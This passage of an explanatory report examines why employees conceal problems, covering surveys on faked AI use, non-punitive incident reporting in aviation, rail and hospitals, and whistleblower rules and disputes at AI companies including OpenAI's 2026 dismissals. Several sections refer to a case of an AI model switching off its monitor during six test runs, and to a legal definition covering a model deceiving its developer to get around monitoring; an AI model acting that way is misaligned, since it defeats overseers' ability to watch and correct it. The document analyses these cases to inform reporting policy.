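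An employee at Meta built a leaderboard of AI token use covering more than 85,000 colleagues. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, an average of more than 100,000 a second, so software must have generated nearly all of that use, though that alone doesn't make the work useless. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in May 2026, and 26 employees sued, alleging that the company counted AI use when choosing whom to dismiss and kept counting it while people were on sick or parental leave.

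Other companies make similar threats. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off people who can't or won't adopt AI, and 77% said that people who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. These employees risk punishment if they use AI too little. In July, however, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that companies had begun to lose interest in high token use because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

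### Do people lie about what AI does for them?

*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees lie about how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. Most surveys instead ask whether people exaggerate their use of AI or their skill with it, which is slightly different from exaggerating its benefits. WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies introduce new tools, ran two of the three surveys below. Fortune (2025, 2026) reported the results. The recruitment firm Howdy.com ran the third, which HR Dive and eWeek covered.

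| Survey | People asked | What they admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 working US adults | 28.3% had pretended to know AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% in 2025 |
| WalkMe, 2025 | Generation Z workers in its US survey | 28.4% exaggerated their AI use to some people, and 13.5% played it down to others |
| Howdy.com, 2025 | 1,047 full-time US professionals | 16% sometimes pretended to use AI |

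The fall in the first row doesn't fit well with the idea that threats cause the pretending, because companies were tracking AI use more closely over the same period. Perhaps more people had learned to use AI and no longer needed to pretend. To isolate the effect of a threat, a survey would have to compare people whose jobs depend on using AI with similar people whose jobs don't.

Pretending may also spread by example. In a GCheck survey on inflated AI skills, covered by the Miami Herald, 70% believed everyone around them was exaggerating too, and nearly half said their employer had no way to check. People who think all their colleagues exaggerate probably feel little discomfort about doing the same, and may expect to look bad if they don't.

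Other employees have reason to understate what AI does. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 US knowledge workers judged identical work and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed using AI. In Writer's survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, and Fortune (2026) reported that some had tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. An executive who totals staff reports about AI could therefore get a figure that is too high or too low, depending on whether staff are more afraid of a boss who wants enthusiasm or of colleagues who think AI users are lazy.

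Executives seem to hear a more cheerful story than workers would tell. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports another WalkMe survey, of 3,750 people in 14 countries, in which 88% of executives said employees had adequate tools but only 21% of workers agreed. Part of that gap may come from wishful thinking by executives rather than false reports by staff. The article's headline goes too far in saying that 80% "outright refuse" to adopt AI. That figure counts both people who had bypassed their company's AI tools to do work by hand in the past 30 days and people who had not used AI at all, and WalkMe says the second group isn't resisting.

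### Who fills in the questionnaire

Anyone frightened enough to hide a fault from a manager may also leave it out of a survey. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, observed this at a global consulting firm, where employees rated several themes in a questionnaire and then discussed them with an AI interviewer in the same sitting. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating, employees gave a favourable rating and later raised a substantive concern. Even in the interview, people softened their concerns or avoided saying who was responsible. Some of them may have been sincere both times, because a person can be content overall and still have one serious worry.

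A survey can also undercount people who hide problems if they are less likely to answer it. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff hide problems and 700 don't. If 10% of those who hide problems answer the survey and 40% of the others do, the company gets 30 answers from the first group and 280 from the second. Even if everyone who answers is honest, the survey shows about 10% of staff hiding problems instead of 30%. If half of the 30 lie, it shows about 5%.

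Surveys can also overstate how many staff hide problems. An outside survey advertised as being about silence on safety may attract people with a grievance. If 30% of staff hide problems, and 40% of them answer but only 10% of the rest do, the survey result will be 63%. A company's own survey is more likely to understate the figure, and one by a campaign group or publicity agency is more likely to overstate it, so the results can differ widely even when both surveys ask the same question at the same workplace.

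An old method gets more honest answers from people who take part in a survey. To estimate how many have hidden something, the survey asks each person to flip a coin privately, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin. But if 600 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin, so about 100 of the other 500, or 20%, have hidden something. The method doesn't help with people who delete the invitation, so it is also useful to compare response rates. A team where two people out of thirty answered may need a visit more urgently than one where everyone answered and complained.

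## Reporting systems that protect the reporter in aviation, rail and medicine

Surveys can measure how many people keep quiet about problems, but not what would get them to speak. Since the 1970s, transport regulators have been trying one way to encourage reports, by letting people disclose their own mistakes to somebody who can't punish them.

### The mountain near Dulles Airport

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), but no system existed for passing the details to pilots at other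 airlines.

The FAA, the regulator in the Boeing case, also licenses American pilots and penalises them for breaking its rules. In 1975 it started a reporting programme that promised to waive penalties in many cases for people who reported promptly, but few did. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to the FAA's record. Aviation groups believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for a study of near-collisions. The FAA had also once offered immunity to people who reported near misses, but it withdrew the offer after about a year, and reports dwindled until that earlier scheme was useless.

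So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's own programme had already offered a waiver, so the waiver alone can't explain the rise. NASA's role may not fully explain it either, because pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, after the FAA accepted that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models.

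### What happens to a report

Suppose air traffic control tells a pilot to descend to 10,000 feet, and the pilot misreads a dial and levels off at 9,500. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report would go through these steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA a form within ten days of the mistake, or of the day when the pilot noticed it or should have. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else can also report.
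2. NASA staff screen the form. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the reporter's name stays on it.
3. With any other report, an analyst may phone the pilot to ask for details. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the people who can fix it, without naming anyone.
4. NASA stamps the date on the strip that carries the pilot's name, sends the strip back and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.

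The pilot keeps the strip. The FAA is not allowed to use the report against the pilot, but if it learns about the mistake another way, such as from a controller, it can investigate and record a violation. It won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that the report was on time, the mistake was not deliberate, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.

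William Reynard, a former director of the system, explained in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that these are two separate protections. "Use immunity" keeps the report itself out of any case against the reporter. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter the penalty even if the FAA has other evidence. Reynard thought such a system could perhaps start without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

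In the concealment inequality, use immunity means that reporting doesn't raise the pilot's chance of being caught, and transactional immunity lowers the penalty if somebody else reports the mistake. A pilot who made an honest mistake therefore risks nothing with the FAA by reporting it, and may gain. The promise of confidentiality seems to have held, since the FAA says that nobody has breached it while NASA has run the system. However, the waiver binds only the FAA and doesn't restrict what an airline may do to its own employee.

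### Does immunity make pilots careless?

The original waiver was much broader. Once anyone had reported an incident, the FAA waived penalties for everybody involved. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish it. Bond said reports to NASA had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

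Congressman John Burton, who chaired the committee that oversaw the FAA, looked into the blocked cases. About 28% had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. Faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures contributed to another 40%. The blocked penalties showed that people had escaped punishment, but neither side had evidence on whether pilots flew less carefully.

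The two sides compromised that summer. Since then, the waiver has covered only the person who reports, and the FAA completes its investigation. If it records a violation, the pilot can't use the waiver again for five years. At first, a recorded violation ended the protection permanently. Reynard believed that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have destroyed the whole system. The narrower one evidently didn't deter everyone, because monthly reports grew from about 400 in the early years to thousands.

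Pilots also have a reason to be careful because they are on board. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation law in the Netherlands, Hudson found no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful. He thought it might even distract them by drawing their attention to whatever seems most likely to get them prosecuted. His conclusions may not apply to people who don't share the danger they create.

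### Ten thousand reports a month

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. Pilots of airliners and air taxis sent 53% of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026. Controllers sent 3%, down from almost 45% in the late 1970s. Controllers now have their own reporting programme, and airlines forward reports to NASA in bulk, so the change is weak evidence of how many mistakes either group makes.

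Most aviation reports no longer go to NASA first. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement* for the government's paperwork review, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines that collect reports themselves. Many pilots are evidently willing to report problems to a company safety programme. NASA's independence mattered a great deal when pilots did not trust the FAA, but it may matter less once a company has earned its staff's trust.

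Processing these reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days and choose some for full analysis. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports got full analysis. On this budget, most reports probably get little more than the initial screening.

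The share of reports that lead to a warning has also dropped. Billings counted 130 alerts from the 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter, or one for every 11 reports. In February 2026 NASA issued 36 alerts, one for every 246 reports. Perhaps more of today's reports describe minor slips or known hazards, or analysts have less time to find the serious ones.

NASA can't fix anything itself, so an alert is only useful if the recipient acts on it. Billings found that recipients were taking action on 70 of the first 108 alerts they answered. More recently, in response to a NASA alert about markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to paint a bigger X, closer to the runway's edge, on a closed area.

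Bond had argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports. That may often have been true of the hazards, but more than 70% of the reports NASA had received by the mid-1990s included a human error, and the people who made these errors often explained how they happened. A radar recording of the aircraft at 9,500 feet wouldn't show that the pilot had misread a dial.

People who volunteer reports are not a representative sample, though. Some report because they care about safety, and others because they think a controller saw them. Analysts may not check a story with other witnesses. The reports can therefore show that a hazard probably exists, but not how common it is. People also choose which problems to report. Hudson describes a study of a petrochemical company where near-miss reports involved equipment more often, and organisation and conflicting goals less often,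 than the company's accidents did. The researcher thought staff reported the problems they believed somebody could fix.

Also, as NASA admits, nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented. It has covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparison group. Aircraft, radar and training have all improved since 1976, so the fall in accidents doesn't prove that the system saved lives. Reynard thought it reasonable to assume that it had, and the warnings make this plausible.

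### Denmark makes silence an offence

Denmark's 2001 law makes it possible to compare reporting before and after the change. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, people were not reporting cases where aircraft came too close together because they feared sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame. Industry representatives explained this to a parliamentary committee, and parliament changed the law.

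Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports now have to report such events, and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or the misuse of alcohol or drugs. Revealing who made a report is an offence. At Naviair, the supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open.

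The law also encourages reporting when two people know about the same mistake, as is often the case. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller is protected only by reporting it too, so a controller who expects the pilot to report has a good reason to do the same.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the results of the system's first two years. Reports of problems in flight operations rose by more than 75%. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About 870 concerned air traffic control, and many of these described types of events that people had not reported before.

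This is good evidence that the whole package worked, but not that immunity itself did. Denmark introduced immunity, secrecy and a duty to report at the same time, so the fine for not reporting may have produced some of the increase. The authority was also judging its own system. Its figures only count reports, so they can't show whether flying became safer.

An employer may still retrain a controller who is immune from punishment, or withdraw their certificate, if safety requires it. The law's supporters stress that these measures aren't meant as punishment, but that may do little to reassure a controller who fears losing the job.

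### Close calls on American railways

Railway workers have to worry about their employer as well as the regulator, which makes their position more like that of staff at an AI company. Under the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), agreements between the railways and the Federal Railroad Administration protect workers who report close calls from disciplinary action by their employer, as well as from fines and the loss of a licence. NASA removes the names from the reports, and a team from the workforce, management and the regulator then looks for causes and suggests remedies. The railway is supposed to tell its staff what changed as a result.

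The evaluations are encouraging but inconclusive. At one of the four railways that first tried the system, all nine measures of safety culture improved and derailments fell by about 15%, according to Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads*. That drop could easily be chance if derailments fell from 100 to 85, but chance would be a hard explanation to defend if they fell from 1,000 to 850. Even a real drop might have other causes, such as better track or new managers who cared more about safety. A railway that volunteers for such a trial may already be improving.

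Later evaluations have looked more at how to run the system and keep it going. Vantuono's *FRA C3RS Strengths, Weaknesses Identified* describes one from 2022 to 2024 that found both strengths and weaknesses. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration*, published in July 2026, covered a trial at one of the large railways. The evaluators collected information from the safety department's leaders and the members of the review team, who know how the system works but are the wrong people to ask why a conductor decided not to use it.

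### The wards that recorded more errors

In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who at the 2024 workshop on AI risk listed reasons people stay silent, published a study of medication errors on eight wards in two American hospitals. Investigators gathered data on errors from patients' charts and from staff over about six months, and surveyed staff about their ward's teamwork and leadership. Wards with better leadership had more recorded errors, although Edmondson had expected good teams to make fewer.

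Edmondson suspected that staff on these wards were simply more willing to talk about their mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results then observed the wards and interviewed their staff. The wards that seemed most open generally had the most recorded errors.

Eight wards is a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that went unnoticed. The better-led wards might have made more mistakes, for example because they had sicker patients. But Edmondson's explanation fits the assistant's observations, and simple arithmetic shows how it could work. If one ward makes 100 errors and records 60% of them, while another makes 150 and records 20%, the first reports 60 errors and the second 30. A hospital director who looks only at these totals would praise the ward that made more errors.

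Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting programme for charter airlines and similar operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, that winter weather and holiday traffic had pushed up the earlier figures, or that fewer people were taking part. In its annual overview, it called the year's lower total encouraging but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

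Sometimes the reason for a change in the number of reports is obvious. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. In most other cases, an organisation needs a second source to interpret its count. Suppose radar shows that aircraft come too close 50 times each year. If controllers reported 20 of those cases last year and 45 this year, the rise is good news because they are reporting a larger share of the cases. Without the radar data, the danger would seem to have more than doubled.

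Setting a target for the number of reports makes that number harder to interpret. People will keep quiet if they get a bonus for a low number, and they may file trivial reports if they get one for a high number, much as employees padded their AI use to reach 200 queries a month.

### Who decides what counts as reckless?

None of these systems protects every kind of conduct, so people need to know what is excluded before they report. Just culture usually distinguishes error, risk-taking and recklessness. A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two nearly identical bottles has made an error, and the hospital should comfort the nurse and change the bottles. A nurse who skips a second check because the ward is busy and everyone else skips it has taken a risk, and probably needs coaching and a more realistic workload. A nurse who knows that skipping the check could kill this patient, and skips it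 anyway to leave early, is reckless and may deserve punishment.

EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting & Assessment* (2006) holds that only a very small proportion of unsafe acts are deliberate and deserve sanctions. If so, most people who report have little to fear from a fair judge, but they have to report without knowing who will judge them.

Hudson, a psychologist, explains why judges often get the middle cases wrong. People break rules because they don't know them, can't follow them in the situation, or think breaking them will help their employer or the public. After an accident, though, the danger looks obvious, so the person who missed it looks careless. Hudson suggests giving a similar professional the same information up to the critical moment, but not the outcome. If the second professional would have done the same, the original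 decision was probably not reckless.

In 2000, Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal cited the Dutch air traffic control agency's experience after the case as evidence that harsh punishment teaches people to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Dekker and Laursen likewise write that reports drop dramatically, or even stop, when a court case threatens to expose the people who made them.

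Prosecutors also have a case, as Hudson acknowledges, because they represent victims and make sure the public learns what happened. If only pilots and controllers decided what was reckless, they might excuse conduct that passengers would find appalling. Hudson proposed that a body drawn half from aviation and half from the prosecution service should list unacceptable acts in advance and revise the list as reports came in. This would remove much of the guesswork about what counts as unacceptable, although nobody can list everything a person might do wrong.

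European Union rules leave more to the employer. According to the Finnish regulator Traficom, each aviation organisation must adopt its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and an employer may not use a report against the people who made it or appear in it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Consulting staff probably makes the rules fairer, but someone still has to decide whether negligence was "gross", and a nervous employee will want to know who.

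### What AI companies lack

The FAA's promise is valuable because American pilots need its licence to work. AI researchers don't need a licence. Some laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but no regulator can waive the penalties that staff say they fear most, such as losing their shares or being blacklisted, because those are up to the employer and the rest of the industry. The railway agreements are a better precedent because the employer has to sign them.

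Airlines also have a strong shared interest in safety. They fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so crews can learn from each other's mistakes. Pilots, as Reynard noted, are usually at risk themselves in an accident. An evaluator who keeps quiet about a model's faults is in much less danger, and the company's competitors may benefit if the faults become public.

A report about a misread dial contains few trade secrets, and NASA can remove the airline's name without losing the lesson. A useful report on why an AI model switched off its monitor might have to describe how the company trained the model and designed the test. If the company removes those details, outsiders may learn very little. Removing the evaluator's name may also do little to hide who filed the report, because perhaps only four people ran the test, while thousands of pilots could have misread the dial.

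Pilots also know when they have made a reportable mistake, because they have been told, for example, which altitude to keep. Barkett and colleagues point out that with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to treating AI as so new that older lessons about safety don't apply, and they list cultures of "no bad news" among the dangers already common in information technology. Fear may silence an AI evaluator for much the same reasons as a controller, but the evaluator will find it harder to work out what to report. Denmark's regulator gave each of its five groups of licence holders a separate list of reportable events, and AI evaluators would need something similar even if they weren't afraid to report.

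## Rules and disputes over reporting inside AI companies

A pilot can look up exactly when the FAA will waive a penalty, but an evaluator at an AI company has to consult their employment contract, the company's policies and local law to work out when they are protected for reporting a problem. Their protection is least clear when the problem breaks no law, which may well be true of the six runs in which a model switched off its monitor.

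### The price of leaving OpenAI in 2024

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested shares unless he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece favouring stronger protection. That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter against confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged.

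People who leave now seem freer to talk. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Someone who wants to keep the job, however, depends on what the employer has promised.

### What the companies promise

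Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

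OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy also covers breaches of the Preparedness Framework, and the company has an anonymous hotline. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of that policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a route to the board for reports about the officer's conduct. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's general code of conduct bans retaliation and offers a helpline that accepts anonymous reports.

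The promises tied to safety policies are clearest for someone who wants to accuse a colleague of breaking a rule. The six runs don't fit this well, because the model misbehaved but nobody at the company had broken a rule when the evaluator found out. If the team lead then left the runs out of the report, that might be a breach, and the evaluator could use the channel to report the lead. So these channels may be better at exposing concealment than at making people comfortable bringing bad news in the first place.

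Independent ratings mostly measure whether companies publish their rules. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Others may have published theirs since. A company could score well with a policy that nobody uses, and the rating wouldn't show what happened to the last person who reported a problem.

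### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team and, according to the three, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

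OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later they published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In it, Korbak and colleagues answer several allegations they had heard from the company or as rumours.

| Allegation | The letter's answer |
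| --- | --- |
| They told The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor | They were not the source and don't know who was. The article hurt their own work on limits for such designs. |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing its rules. He tried to follow them as they stood. |
| Balesni said too much to outsiders | He was working on commitments between companies, in discussion with board members and top executives. He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
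| Wang read an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| They shared a memo meant for the board | Nobody had raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake. |

The letter is more about the people still at OpenAI than about the writers getting their jobs back. If conduct that was normal one month can lead to sudden dismissal the next, they write, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

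Korbak said that when he was dismissed, the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni said he heard in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He called the official reason a pretext.

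### OpenAI's account

OpenAI denied all of this. In a public statement on 9 October, it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

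OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The word "beyond" suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

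More details came out later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, the other nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026) relays this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, along with the researchers' statement that they never shared confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they make it hard for either side to prove what the chats contained.

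OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the three researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree that OpenAI's official reason for dismissing the three was how they handled information, and that talking to outsiders was part of Korbak's job. Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether the contacts with outsiders broke a rule, whether anything confidential got out, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed people for the same conduct if they had worked on something else. OpenAI has not published the evidence that could settle these questions.

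In the published accounts, neither side says that any of the three lost their job for telling a manager about a particular fault in a model. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes its own staff for reporting bad news, and better evidence that the rules on talking to outsiders were unclear. The letter says directly that they were unclear, and OpenAI agreed with its recommendations, which include writing clearer rules.

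Wang's case is the closest to those the aviation programmes cover. If her account is right, she made a mistake, reported it herself within minutes, and lost her job partly because of it. The FAA waives penalties for pilots in roughly that position, though not for deliberate acts. OpenAI says there was more than one violation. Colleagues who know only Wang's version might conclude that if they open the wrong email, they should close it and say nothing.

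### Has the case frightened anyone?

Staff can become more careful about what they say even if they don't believe the three researchers. Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and thinks a frank talk with an outside assessor carries a 5% risk of dismissal. The expected loss from the talk is $100,000. If OpenAI's rules made clear what the evaluator may tell an assessor, the risk might fall to 0.1%, and the expected loss to $2,000. Clearer rules would therefore help even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely true.

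So far, the main evidence that the dismissals have discouraged staff from speaking up is the researchers' own warning. They could talk to former colleagues, but they were also in a dispute with the company. In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic talked to the news site Axios about unreleased models, and some employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) doesn't name them. Their willingness to talk to a reporter, at least anonymously, could mean that the dismissals had little effect, or that people had stopped trusting internal channels.

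A before-and-after comparison would be much better evidence. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing in July, so open disagreement was common then. OpenAI could compare the number of concerns its staff raised in the three months before and after October. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey was collecting answers months before the dismissals, so it could also show a change if enough people answered afterwards.

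The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR one of its four embedded assessors.

### The warnings that executives had heard

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

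The letter also cites a New York Times report about the Hugging Face incident. Months before the break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

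If the report is accurate, OpenAI's account of the incident left out something important. Unclear duties may explain why some signals did not reach the company's leaders, but this warning did reach them, and they put the release schedule first. Constantin's description of the letter gives no sign that OpenAI punished the two employees. A promise of protection would have changed little for them, since they had already spoken up.

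### A fault that breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Suppose the team lead believes the six runs point to a serious danger, tells a superior, and loses a promotion. The table shows how much each law would help the team lead in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Would it protect the lead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the runs point to a catastrophic danger or the company has broken the act |
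| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No, but the state's general labour law might |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Linked since August 2026 | Partly, if the lead has good reason to suspect a breach of EU rules |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |

#### California

SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against or use contracts to silence employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator and the team lead would probably qualify, but a product manager or a salesperson who found the same logs might not.

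The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. Six unusual programming runs seem unlikely to meet it.

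The second is that the developer has violated the act itself. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out of their comparison. The largest developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and no developer covered by the act may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. So the six runs may break no law, but omitting them from a report that the framework requires might. An employee who reports the omission would then have a stronger case than one who reports only the fault.

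SB 53 also makes it easier for employees to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right in such a case. Under the act, an employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

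Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The six runs happened during a programming test, so that exception might not apply, but someone would still have to decide whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the team lead has reduced the runs to "3%" in a summary, the people responsible for that decision may never consider it.

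#### New York

New York's RAISE Act gives the largest developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The act doesn't protect whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law already protects private employees who tell a supervisor about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most other states protect only reports of legal violations.

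An evaluator in a New York office may therefore have better protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than a colleague in San Francisco who ran the same test. A court would still have to decide whether six runs show a "substantial and specific" danger.

#### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also covers contractors and former employees. If someone shows that they reported a breach and were then treated badly, the employer has to prove that the treatment was unconnected to the report.

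The directive covers breaches of EU rules, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without being strictly illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A lead who thinks the company is ignoring the six runs could argue that it is failing in this duty. That argument would be harder to make for a lead who is only passing on a disappointing test result.

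The protection mostly helps people who work in Europe, while many of the relevant tests take place in California. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act goes a little further. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The surveys would show whether a policy works, but few company promises include anything like them.

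#### Washington

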